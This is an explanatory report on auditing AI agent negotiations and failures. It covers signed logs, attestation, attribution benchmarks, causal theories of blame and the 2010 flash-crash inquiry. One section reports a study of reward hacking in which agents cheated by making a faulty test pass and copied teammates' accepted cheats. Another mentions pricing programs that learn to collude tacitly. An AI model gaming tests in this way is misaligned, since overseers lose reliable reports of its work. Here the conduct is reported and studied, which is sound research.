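About 20 hashes can prove that a particular record is in a log of a million, because each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof and 2^20 is 1,048,576. With SHA-256, those hashes take up 640 bytes. A similar proof can show that today's log extends yesterday's without altering it.

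If the airline registers its $380 offer at 10:02, it can't later deny making the offer or claim a different price. But registration must be prompt. Shaw's service signs checkpoints of its chain at intervals, and in some exported logs no checkpoint yet covered several hundred of the newest entries. A dishonest administrator could delete such entries without breaking any signature.

The operator of the transparency log could also be dishonest, for example by showing different roots to different people. Auditors can catch this by comparing the roots they received. For deployments that need protection against a compromised transparency service, Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend registering records with several services and checking that the services agree.

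### Attestation

Attestation provides evidence about the software that wrote a record. Typically, the computer's hardware hashes the recording program as it loads and signs the hash with a built-in key. A separate verifier compares this hash with that of an approved version, and the record includes or refers to the verifier's finding. Kühlewind and Birkholz adopt the general architecture for this process that the IETF published in 2023.

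In the flight case, attestation could show that the airline was running an unmodified recording program when it saved the $1,150 price. This would help rule out a program that the airline had altered to drop cheap offers. Kühlewind and Birkholz use attestation to check whether a record is authentic, and a transparency log to check whether it existed as claimed. Both are optional in their architecture, which allows attestations of different strengths, the weakest being a company's own signed statement. If hardware evidence is unavailable, they suggest recording its absence, which seems sensible because an auditor might otherwise assume that someone had checked.

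### An unaltered record can be false or incomplete

Each of these protections leaves a particular way to mislead an auditor:

| Protection | What it can expose | How a false or incomplete record could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | An edit to an earlier entry | The owner rebuilds the chain or drops the newest entries |
| Signature | A change by anyone without the key | The key's owner signs a false entry |
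| Transparency log | A change or denial after registration | The owner registers a false entry or never registers a true one |
| Attestation | An unapproved recording program | An approved program receives false data |

Suppose the airline's booking system sends the recorder an entry showing that economy had sold out, although ten seats were available. The approved program saves the entry, the airline signs it, and the transparency log issues a receipt. Every check succeeds even though the entry is false, because the checks prove only that the airline made the statement at 10:02. Mih and colleagues likewise state that registration proves only that a signed claim existed at a given time. It does not establish that the claim is true, that the party registered everything it should have, or that no contradictory record exists elsewhere.

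The best way to test whether an entry is true is usually to compare it with a record from someone who had different interests or information. For example, the agency may have a copy of an economy offer that the airline sent at 10:01, or another customer may have bought an economy seat at 10:03. This is the main reason to have each party record its own behaviour, because cryptography can preserve two companies' conflicting records but cannot show which is true.

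Omissions are harder to find. In an internet draft that Shaw cites, Zhang argues that an auditor cannot tell from the records alone whether something went unrecorded. Outside evidence can help. Shaw detected the seven missing decisions because the clients had kept their own lists of what the service had told them. In the flight case, the agency could keep every reply from the airline and compare them with the airline's log. This would reveal missing messages but not internal steps, such as a rule in the airline's software that hid cheap seats from this agency.

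Kühlewind and Birkholz say their architecture does not solve three problems: a hostile service can refuse to record what happened, the operators in every role can collude, and the model behind an agent may pursue the wrong aims, which no record can correct.

An auditor can sometimes detect a refusal. If the agency has a signed request to the airline and the airline has no matching entry, the auditor knows that something is missing, but not whether bad faith or a crash caused it. Collusion can go undetected even when some parties aren't involved. The agency and the airline could agree to leave out the $380 offer and both record that only business class was available. The user's agent never saw the cheaper offer, so its accurate log would not contradict them.

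### What has been measured

There is little evidence on how well all this works in practice. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, combines three studies, which cover the overhead of protected records, the state of public agent software, and missing logs. The researchers built the tools used in all three, and they acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case.

The tool Aegis intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run. It scans the arguments for signs of danger, applies the operator's policies, and then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person. It also saves a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so few users would notice the delay.

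Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers selected, and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its main limitation for the flight case is that it reliably records only the program that made the call and its session, not the full delegation chain. It could show that the agency's agent requested a business-class fare, but might not show that the request began with a user who wanted to spend $400.

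The slowdown also depends on how firmly the system guarantees that a record survives. Shaw's service, which saves each record before answering, spent an average of 12.9 of its 28.6 milliseconds per decision on this step under light load. According to a separate test, only about 2.5 milliseconds of that was spent waiting for the disk. Shaw also describes a prototype by Beshane that handled 27,193 requests per second when it held records in memory, but about 242 when it forced each record to disk. These systems ran on different machines, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that signing and hashing are fast enough to be practical, and that the slowdown will matter mainly in systems that make many decisions per second and must not lose a record.

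Nian and colleagues also report a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner, described in *Agent Audit* (2026), examines Python code and configuration files without running the agent. It produced 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from a language model without checking it.

These findings are only a proxy for auditability, because the scan did not measure whether the projects' logs could support an audit. Nian and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a system with unchecked inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. But how secure a program is may not indicate how good its records are, or whether it keeps any.

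The findings are not all confirmed flaws either. *AgentLens* (2026) points out that a problem a scanner finds in code may be impossible to trigger in a running agent. A later version of the scanner reported 680 findings in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and an automatic filter classified 615 of them as likely false alarms.

**Missing logs.** *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for auditing agents when only their final text remains, for example because someone pasted it into an email. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. The shift is too small for a reader to notice, but an auditor with all the keys can calculate which one best fits each passage and where one agent's text ends and another's begins.

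In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 82% and 87% of the text to the right agent. Language models given only the unmarked text reached at most 33%. The method did not significantly reduce the agents' accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

Knowing who wrote a passage is much easier than knowing who caused a failure. On a different dataset of failed tasks, the researchers removed the agents' names from the transcripts and asked a language model to identify the agent responsible. They tried three ways of presenting the transcript:

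| How the model read the transcript | Names present | Names removed, recovered from hidden signals | Names removed, no signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54% | 24% | 4% |
| One step at a time | 33% | 22% | 0% |
| By repeatedly halving it | 43% | 22% | 0% |

The hidden signals clearly helped, but the model still named the wrong agent in more than three-quarters of cases, so its answers would be a poor basis for a refund claim. The first column shows that the model was often wrong even when the transcript identified every speaker.

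The method also requires the user's supplier, the agency and the airline to install it before the purchase and register their keys with an auditor. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test agents that try to remove or forge it. A company willing to install hidden signals could more easily keep a signed log, so the method is probably most useful as a backup for text separated from its records.

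## Can the cause of an outcome be found from the record?

Even if the user's supplier, the agency and the airline all hand over complete, signed logs, an auditor still has to work out which entries led to the $1,150 ticket. Researchers call this failure attribution, which means finding which agent and which step caused a task to fail. It is harder than ordinary debugging because agents can fail silently. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts them with traditional programs, which raise an error at the point of failure. An agent may carry on after a bad decision whose consequences appear only many steps later.

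### The decisive step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the task in a way that later studies have mostly adopted. A mistake in a failed run is decisive if the run would have succeeded with a correct action in its place, keeping every earlier step unchanged and letting the later steps adjust.

Z(τ) is 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ^(i,t) is the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected. The mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, meaning Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0. A run may contain several decisive mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest and call its step the decisive step. If the user's agent left the $400 limit out of its message at step 3, and everyone else would have respected the limit, step 3 is decisive.

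Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. The difference matters when some component has the job of catching other components' mistakes. Say the user's agent misreads a fare as refundable at step 5, and a checking program approves the purchase at step 7 without comparing the fare with the user's request, as it should have. Zhang and colleagues' rule selects step 5, because a correct reading would have prevented the purchase, while Chen and colleagues' rule selects step 7, because the check could still have stopped it. To apply the second rule, an auditor needs a record of who was supposed to check what.

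### Two errors that were each sufficient

Both rules build on the counterfactual idea of causation, in which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates its best-known weakness with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The but-for test therefore fails to count Suzy's throw as a cause.

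Agents can create a similar problem. In a new version of the flight case, the only seat under $400 is an economy seat on an evening flight, at $380. The user is free all day, but the user's agent asks only about morning flights. The agency's agent, for its part, asks the airline only for business class. Each mistake is enough to hide the cheap seat:

| User's agent asks about | Agency's agent asks about | Does the $380 seat turn up? |
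|---|---|---|
| Mornings only | Business class only | No (the actual case) |
| All day | Business class only | No |
| Mornings only | All cabins | No |
| All day | All cabins | Yes |

Correcting either mistake alone would not change the outcome, so neither agent counts as a cause under the but-for test. That result is wrong, because the user would have found the seat if both agents had searched properly.

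*Causes and Explanations*, by Halpern and Pearl, proposes a definition of cause that can handle this case. They describe a situation with variables and equations. Here A is 1 if the user's agent searches only mornings, B is 1 if the agency's agent searches only business class, and M is 1 if the user misses the seat. Either mistake is enough to make the user miss the seat, so M = max(A, B). Their original definition allows an auditor to set B to 0 and check whether M then depends on A. It does, so the mistake by the user's agent is a cause. By the same reasoning, the mistake by the agency's agent is also a cause.

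Halpern's 2015 version is stricter, because the auditor can hold other variables only at their actual values. With B held at 1, changing A does not affect the outcome, but changing both A and B does. The cause is therefore the pair of mistakes, and each one is "part of a cause". Under either version, both agents contributed to the outcome.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define an event's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. In the flight example, the auditor has to correct one other mistake before the outcome depends on either agent's mistake, so N is 1 and each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

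Their own example is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to switch before any one voter became critical, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1. These responsibilities need not add up to 1, so the two halves in the flight example don't provide a formula for splitting a refund.

The result also depends on which outcome the auditor asks about. The user's agent made another mistake when it accepted a fare above its limit. If the question is why the user paid $1,150, that acceptance has a responsibility of 1, because refusing the offer would have prevented the payment regardless of the other mistakes. Each of the two faulty searches still has a responsibility of 1/2, assuming the agent would have taken the cheap seat if it had seen it.

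Zhang and colleagues' rule is harder to apply to the missed seat. It lets later actions adjust "to ensure correctness", so on a literal reading, correcting the user's agent also corrects the agency's later search, and the first mistake is decisive. If the auditor instead leaves the agency's software as it was, no single step is decisive. Two auditors could therefore follow the same rule and disagree about whether there was a decisive step.

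Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what the agent knew. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has live bullets and none of the marksmen knows which, the marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Neither number reflects intentions or what else the agent could have done, so they do not settle moral or legal questions. They seem to match ordinary judgement fairly well, though. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Gerstenberg and Lagnado found that the responsibility measure predicted how people assign responsibility within a group better than a simple counterfactual test did.

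The theory is far from settled. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account, which Pearl and Halpern have revised several times. A more practical difficulty is that every verdict depends on the model. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that an event can be a cause in one model and not in a closely related one. For example, an auditor who never saw the query from the user's agent, and assumed that it covered the whole day, would blame the agency alone.

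### How well software finds the decisive step

In most experiments, a language model reads the log of a failed task and tries to name the agent and step at fault. Who&When, an early benchmark for this published by Zhang and colleagues in 2025, has 184 failures from 127 systems that tried to answer difficult research questions. A program assembled most of the systems. The other failures came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which one agent directs specialists such as a web-browsing agent. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures.

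The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the responsible step. On the Magentic-One logs, no method found the step more than 8.77% of the time. These scores are out of date, partly because the models were much weaker than today's and partly because the logs contained what agents wrote but not what they had been given to read.

Chen and colleagues measured how much the missing inputs matter. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three systems, and its traces include every agent's instructions and the messages it received. They gave the traces to an agent that could look up individual steps, driven by the 2024 model GPT-4o:

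| Evidence available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The judging agent was also given the correct answer to each task, or told whether the finished code had passed its tests. Without this information, its scores on full traces fell to 59.1% and 26.1%.

Inputs help because a sequence of outputs shows only the order in which agents wrote. If the agency's agent asks for business class, the request looks like that agent's own mistake until the auditor sees the message the agent was answering. In a dispute between companies, those inputs are in three different places, so an outsider may be limited to something close to the first row.

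Early mistakes were particularly hard to find in Magentic-One. The judging agent located 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run, compared with 52% in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning error may show no effect until something later breaks. A limit left out of the first message of a negotiation could be similarly hard to spot.

Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, published higher scores in October. Their method has three stages:

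1. For each step, a model estimates which earlier steps it depended on.
2. The model examines the most likely of these links and judges whether the later step used the earlier information faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one.
3. It reads the whole run again with these findings and names the decisive step, which can be one that the second stage did not flag.

In one case studied by Guo and colleagues, a program correctly calculated that Braintree and Honolulu are the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error reached the final answer. A map of where each agent got its information would trace the answer back to a correct calculation, so finding the error requires comparing the two messages. Such maps alone gave mixed results, but adding the comparisons improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage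 points on the four datasets where this was tested.

Across 1,228 failures in five datasets, BLADE averaged 66.8% for the agent and 57.6% for the step. The average conceals a large difference between natural failures and ones that researchers created by inserting an error into a run:

| Failures | Right agent, BLADE | Right step, BLADE | Right step, one plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, Magentic-One | 84.0% | 80.9% | 78.7% |
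| Natural failures, Magentic-One | 58.6% | 31.0% | 24.1% |
| Natural failures, automatically assembled teams | 66.7% | 54.0% | 50.0% |

The first two rows concern the same agent system. A model that reads the log once also does far better on the inserted errors than on natural failures, so the gap comes mainly from the type of failure rather than the method. An inserted error has a known location and usually occurs in an otherwise sound run, while natural runs often contain several mistakes. Run length probably contributes too. On the inserted errors, BLADE's step accuracy fell from 78.8% in runs with four to seven agent steps to 56.1% in longer ones.

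Inserted errors can also leave unintended clues. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs with inserted errors, a progress ledger revealed the altered step because its copy of the instruction no longer matched the log. They removed the ledger entries before testing. For a real complaint, the 31.0% is a better guide than the 80.9%.

Newer models do better on natural failures even without a special method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) tested several recent commercial models on Who&When logs. The best step accuracy was 52.4% on the automatically assembled teams, from GPT-5.6 Terra, and 39.3% on Magentic-One, from Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the Magentic-One cases. These results are much better than those from 2025, but the Magentic-One percentages are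 consistent with a test set of only 28 logs, in which one case would change the score by almost four points. Some models may also have seen the benchmark's answers, which have been public since 2025.

Zheng and colleagues also found that small models detect more than they report. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, asked for the faulty step in logs from the automatically assembled teams, was right at most 14.3% of the time. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity was right 47.6% of the time. Low scores may therefore understate what models can detect in a log, but an auditor who rents a commercial model usually can't access its internal activity.

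### Testing a suspected cause by replay

A model that reads a log produces a hypothesis about the cause, which an investigator can test by replay. The investigator restores the system to just before the suspected step, changes that step, and lets the agents continue. Replay applies the counterfactual definition, and it should be more convincing than any reading of the log.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated the procedure in *DoVer*. Their software hypothesizes that a particular step was faulty, rewrites the coordinating agent's plan or instruction at that point, and reruns the task three times. They count the hypothesis as validated if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the new instruction in at least two runs but make little progress.

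In 99 attempts on one set of tasks from Who&When, 16.2% of the hypotheses were validated, 5.1% were partly validated, and 21.2% were refuted. The other 57.6% were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the change. In one case, the software told a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down one page. The rerun therefore could not show whether the hypothesis was right. On easier tasks, the inconclusive share fell to 28.6%.

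Replay is hard in part because a model's output is partly random, so two runs from the same starting point can end differently. Suppose a failed purchase would succeed in 30% of unedited reruns. An irrelevant edit would then pass the two-out-of-three test about 22% of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216). An auditor should therefore also rerun the task many more than three times without the edit.

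Small differences accumulate as a run continues. Chen and colleagues examined only the three steps after each change because longer windows brought in more randomness from the model, noise from tools and unrelated changes of plan. They also found that many failures had deeper design faults that one correction could not repair. The short window shows whether the agent behaved better locally, but not whether the task would have succeeded.

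Replay also requires more than a transcript. Ma and colleagues could not use the published Who&When logs, because messages alone do not restore what each agent had in memory or in its browser. They had to rerun the tasks with software that saved the system's full state at every step.

Outside services also make it harder to rerun the agents. By the time the traveller complains, the $380 seat has gone and the airline may have changed its prices. The auditor can feed the agents the airline's saved replies, but only up to the step under investigation. If the auditor changes the request from business class to all cabins, the saved reply no longer matches the request. The auditor then needs the airline's agent as it was on the day, with that day's seat inventory, or a simulation of it. A conclusion drawn from a simulation is only as reliable as the simulation's assumptions about what the airline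 would have offered.

### When experts disagree about the culprit

All the accuracy scores compare a model's answer with a human label. If experts cannot agree on the label, a low score may be due as much to the question as to the model. Zhang and colleagues' annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 Who&When cases and judged the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had tried several strategies, each with its own mistakes. In five, two agents shared the fault. For example, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click a button that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven of the 14, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. Some cases had more than one of these problems.

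They also argue that different corrections can each repair the same failure. This is the reverse of the missed $380 seat, where no single correction was enough. For example, the purchase of a non-refundable ticket might not happen if either the user's agent or a separate checking program read the conditions properly. Both mistakes would then pass the but-for test and have a degree of responsibility of 1. Choosing the earliest mistake gives a single answer, but that choice is only a convention.

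*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MP-Bench, a benchmark built around this disagreement. Three experts independently marked every step they considered faulty in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some disagreements reflected different views about how to do the task. An expert who expected the agents to search the web first might fault a decision to write code, while another would find it acceptable.

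In and colleagues therefore ask models to rank the suspicious steps and compare the result with a ranking based on how many experts marked each step. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on logs from Magentic-One (random guessing scored 0.13) and 0.79 on logs from automatically assembled teams (random guessing scored 0.31). They conclude that earlier benchmarks understated models' ability by accepting only a single cause.

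That conclusion is only partly convincing. It is easier to score well on a ranking than on a single step, so the two kinds of score are not comparable. The experts could also mark as many steps as they liked, so a step that only one of them marked may be a minor fault that the others let pass, not a sign that they disagreed about the main one. Ma and colleagues' review also suggests that models struggle with the task even when the labels are clear. GPT-5 found the right step in 53% of the 15 cases with clear labels and 7% of the uncertain ones, so unclear labels explain much of the low score but not all of it.

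Another reply is that better evidence and clearer rules can reduce disagreement. Chen and colleagues' annotators worked from full traces and applied the rule about who was supposed to catch a mistake. Before any discussion, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is unclear how much of this agreement came from the fuller traces and how much from the rule.

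More logging can resolve a dispute about what an agent saw, but not one about what it should have done, unless the parties agreed on that beforehand. If the agency had promised to pass on every price limit, an auditor could call its omission a mistake without working out the ideal booking strategy. Where no such duty exists, it seems more honest to report several contributing steps, with the evidence for each, than to pick one as the cause.

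### Outcomes with no single faulty step

Sometimes the cause is spread across a group or lies in the group's rules. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads between agents, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

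Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid found that most of the increase came from a single sentence, which told teams that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Of 68 single agents who saw that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record but did not see the sentence. An auditor looking for the first agent to cheat would find one but miss the sentence that led so many agents to cheat.

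A teammate's example had a far stronger effect. When the record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that read it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed its label. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

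The but-for test works poorly here because the influences overlap. With GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and three raised it to 94%. Removing one of the three would therefore have made little difference to an agent that saw them all. If any one of them was enough to make that agent cheat, each would have a degree of responsibility of 1/3.

Vaid found these causes by changing one label or sentence and comparing many runs. A single log could show that an agent opened the record and then wrote a cheat, but not that it would have behaved honestly otherwise. Many agents cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but Vaid gives more weight to the label experiments because written reasoning can leave out the real cause.

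The results vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The results may not extend to other kinds of work, since every task was a programming problem. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Pricing algorithms raise a different problem, because the agents need not make any mistake. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which simple learning programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The programs exchanged no messages, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. Its rival cut prices in response, and both then gradually returned to the high level. The threat of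 this price war made undercutting unprofitable.

If two airlines' programs did this, an investigator would find no offer, acceptance or agreed terms between them. Each log would show a program watching public prices and choosing the most profitable response, as its owner intended. The explanation is in how each program reacts to the other, which may be visible only in a long price history or when someone disturbs the pattern. A search for the decisive step would be of little use, because it starts by replacing an incorrect action with a correct one, and here each action would look correct.

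### From failed tasks to negotiated terms

The benchmarks above mostly concern agents that share a goal, on tasks with a correct answer. A negotiation has neither a shared goal nor a correct answer. The $1,150 sale is a failure for the traveller and quite possibly a success for the airline. The formal definition needs a function Z that determines whether a run failed, and each principal in a negotiation would define Z differently.

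The methods still apply when one principal's mandate supplies the standard. If an agent buys a ticket above the traveller's $400 limit, the traveller's auditor can define that as a failure and trace it back through the log, much as Chen and colleagues do. The benchmark scores roughly indicate how reliably a model would do this, and they suggest that a person should check its answer. Negotiations could be easier than the benchmark tasks because they may involve only a few typed messages, or harder because each company holds part of the trace and has reasons to withhold it.

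The scores are much less useful for explaining why the parties agreed on one acceptable price rather than another. Suppose the traveller's agent pays $390 when the airline would have taken $350. The agent has stayed within its limit and may have made no identifiable mistake. To explain the price, an auditor would need to know the airline's lowest acceptable fare, which an ordinary record of the negotiation does not contain, and how the airline's agent would have responded to a firmer offer.

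What counts as an error also changes when agents' interests conflict. BLADE treats it as a possible fault when an agent adopts another's information without checking it or misinterprets a correct source. That is reasonable in a team, but in a negotiation the source may be bluffing, and a buyer who believes a false claim about the seller's costs may have understood the message correctly. The claim can be a cause of the high price without being a mistake by the agent that made it.

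Controlled reruns are the most promising tool for such questions. In Liu's study, an internet customer's agent revealed the $145 threshold and got a credit of exactly that amount. An auditor could delete the remark, run the rest of the negotiation many times, and compare the average credit. A clear increase would be good evidence that the remark cost the customer money. The test is feasible in Liu's benchmark because the provider follows fixed rules. A real provider would have to give the auditor access to its agent and to the private limits the agent was protecting.

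## What have investigations of past incidents shown?

Financial regulators can demand much more evidence than a traveller's auditor, who usually can't make an airline hand over its agent or its private limits. In 2010 they used those powers to explain the flash crash, an outcome that many automated parties had produced together. On the afternoon of 6 May, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes. The trading programs exchanged orders rather than sentences, and none ran on a language model. But like the agents in the flight case, they acted for parties with opposing interests, and each firm held only part of the evidence.

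### How regulators reconstructed the flash crash

Two agencies investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures (contracts to trade something later at a price fixed now). The fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The times below are from Berman's *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), a speech by an SEC official, and from *The Flash Crash* by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016).

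| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | An investment company's program starts selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts |
| 2:40 | Standing offers to buy E-Minis are down to 15,000 contracts, from about 100,000 that morning |
| 2:42 to 2:45 | The E-Mini loses nearly 5% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds, after which the price recovers |
| 2:46 to 2:50 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fall from $39.98 to one cent and return to $39.51 |
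| 3:00 | Most share prices have largely recovered |

The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) appeared 12 days after the crash. Berman acknowledges that it contained facts and lines of inquiry but no real explanations. Yet the agencies had already analysed trades in more than 19 billion shares, and the best prices quoted for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that the final report came out on 30 September, almost five months after the crash.

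The E-Mini trades on a single exchange, so the CFTC assembled its order book, the list of unfilled orders, within a few weeks. Shares trade on many exchanges, each with its own formats and databases, and a dedicated SEC team needed three months to combine the data. Even matching a trade to the price on offer at that moment was difficult. Data suppliers warned the SEC that reconstructing events to the millisecond was impossible because of delays and uncertainties in the records, so the team mostly worked with totals for each minute.

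The other half of the investigation examined why firms acted as they did. From June to mid-August, teams of 20 or more SEC staff interviewed trading firms, brokers, fund managers and exchanges in sessions lasting several hours. They asked each firm how it normally traded, what it had done that afternoon, and why.

Interviews with trading firms changed the direction of the SEC's inquiry. The SEC had expected to hear about trading pauses on the New York Stock Exchange and about exchanges that had stopped sending orders to one another. Instead, firms said they had stopped trading because prices were moving too fast or because they had reached their risk or loss limits. Some could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data fault. The SEC needed the interviews to learn these reasons because the order data could show only that the firms had stopped trading.

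### What the report concluded, and who disagreed

The regulators concluded that there had been two separate shortages of buyers, the first in the E-Mini. An investment company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, had used a program to sell its 75,000 contracts without a limit on price or time. The exchange operator, CME Group (2010), adds that the program was designed to make up 9% of trading. Any burst of trading by others would therefore have made it sell faster. Fast trading programs reacted to the sales, and longer-term buyers could not keep up.

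The second shortage followed in individual shares, after firms saw the E-Mini fall and pulled back. Some of the remaining orders then traded at absurd prices, such as one cent for Accenture. The SEC could work out which shortage came first only after it had combined the exchanges' data.

CME Group disputed the importance of the large order. The order made up less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes, and the program sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. CME Group also pointed out that other traders did not know the order's total size.

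Berman addressed this kind of objection in a speech 12 days later. The regulators already knew that the individual sales did not line up with every price movement. They argued that the order changed how other traders behaved, and that this effect took a few minutes to spread. This reply is reasonable because a seller's share of trading does not measure whether the crash would have happened without that seller. But it also makes the regulators' claim harder to test, because the claim depends on how other firms' programs would have behaved without the order.

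In April 2015, the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel in order to mislead other traders (CFTC, 2015). His program placed four to six very large sell orders at once and kept moving them to stay a few steps away from the best price, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to fill them. The CFTC alleged that this also contributed to the conditions behind the crash.

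The trade publication Hedgeweek gives details from a later court order. Sarao's program modified its orders more than 81,000 times that day, and only 81 contracts were traded. The orders made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the order book. They disappeared at 2:40, shortly before the steepest part of the fall. In November 2016, CFTC (2016) announced that Sarao had admitted manipulating the E-Mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010.

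Whether an order is spoofing depends on the trader's intent, which the order itself doesn't record. But Sarao's intent was fairly easy to infer from his pattern of cancellations and the design of his program. Regulators had examined the full E-Mini order book in 2010, so the record evidently contained his orders by then. It still took nearly five years for anyone to accuse him and publicly connect the orders with the crash.

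Sarao's admission did not settle whether his orders helped cause the crash. Aldrich and colleagues analysed every order book message, timed to the millisecond, and found little or no relationship between large orders far from the best price and later price movements. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash and find the regulators' account consistent with the data. They concede that some firms' programs may have been monitoring for such orders and withdrawn from the market because of them. Analysts cannot rule this out because they do not have the specifications of the programs that were trading that day.

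The recovery is difficult to explain for the same reason. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a fund that follows the S&P 500 fell further and further behind as prices dropped. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the late trades began to be marked as delayed, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. The five-second pause in E-Mini trading had ended shortly before. Either event could have restored traders' confidence, and the delay may have been only a result of heavy trading. Berman gives some reason to doubt that the delay mattered much, since most of the firms the SEC interviewed used the exchanges' own price feeds.

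Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, found that the most active high-frequency traders in the E-Mini kept the same trading pattern as prices fell. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, offer suggestive evidence that traders stopped exploiting price differences between markets, which left a large seller dependent on the buyers in one market. These accounts are mostly compatible with the regulators' version but disagree about which condition mattered most.

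### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In 2010, US regulators had no ready source of combined order data. SEC chair Gensler (2023) recalled that some exchanges kept audit trails at the time, but that these varied in format, completeness and accuracy. About three weeks after the flash crash that May, the SEC proposed a rule requiring a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It adopted the rule in 2012 and, in 2016, approved the exchanges' plan for building the database.

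The trail follows each order in US shares and share options from its creation through any routing, change, cancellation or execution, and identifies the brokers who handled it. Berman had wanted something close to this in 2010, and told his audience that with it he could have given the speech a few months earlier.

The trail would have helped with only part of the investigation, however. It does not cover futures, so it would not have included the E-Mini orders that the regulators blamed, or Sarao's. It also does not record the reasons for orders. It could show that a firm stopped quoting prices at 2:46, but not whether the firm had reached a loss limit or distrusted its data, so the SEC would still have needed the interviews it conducted that summer.

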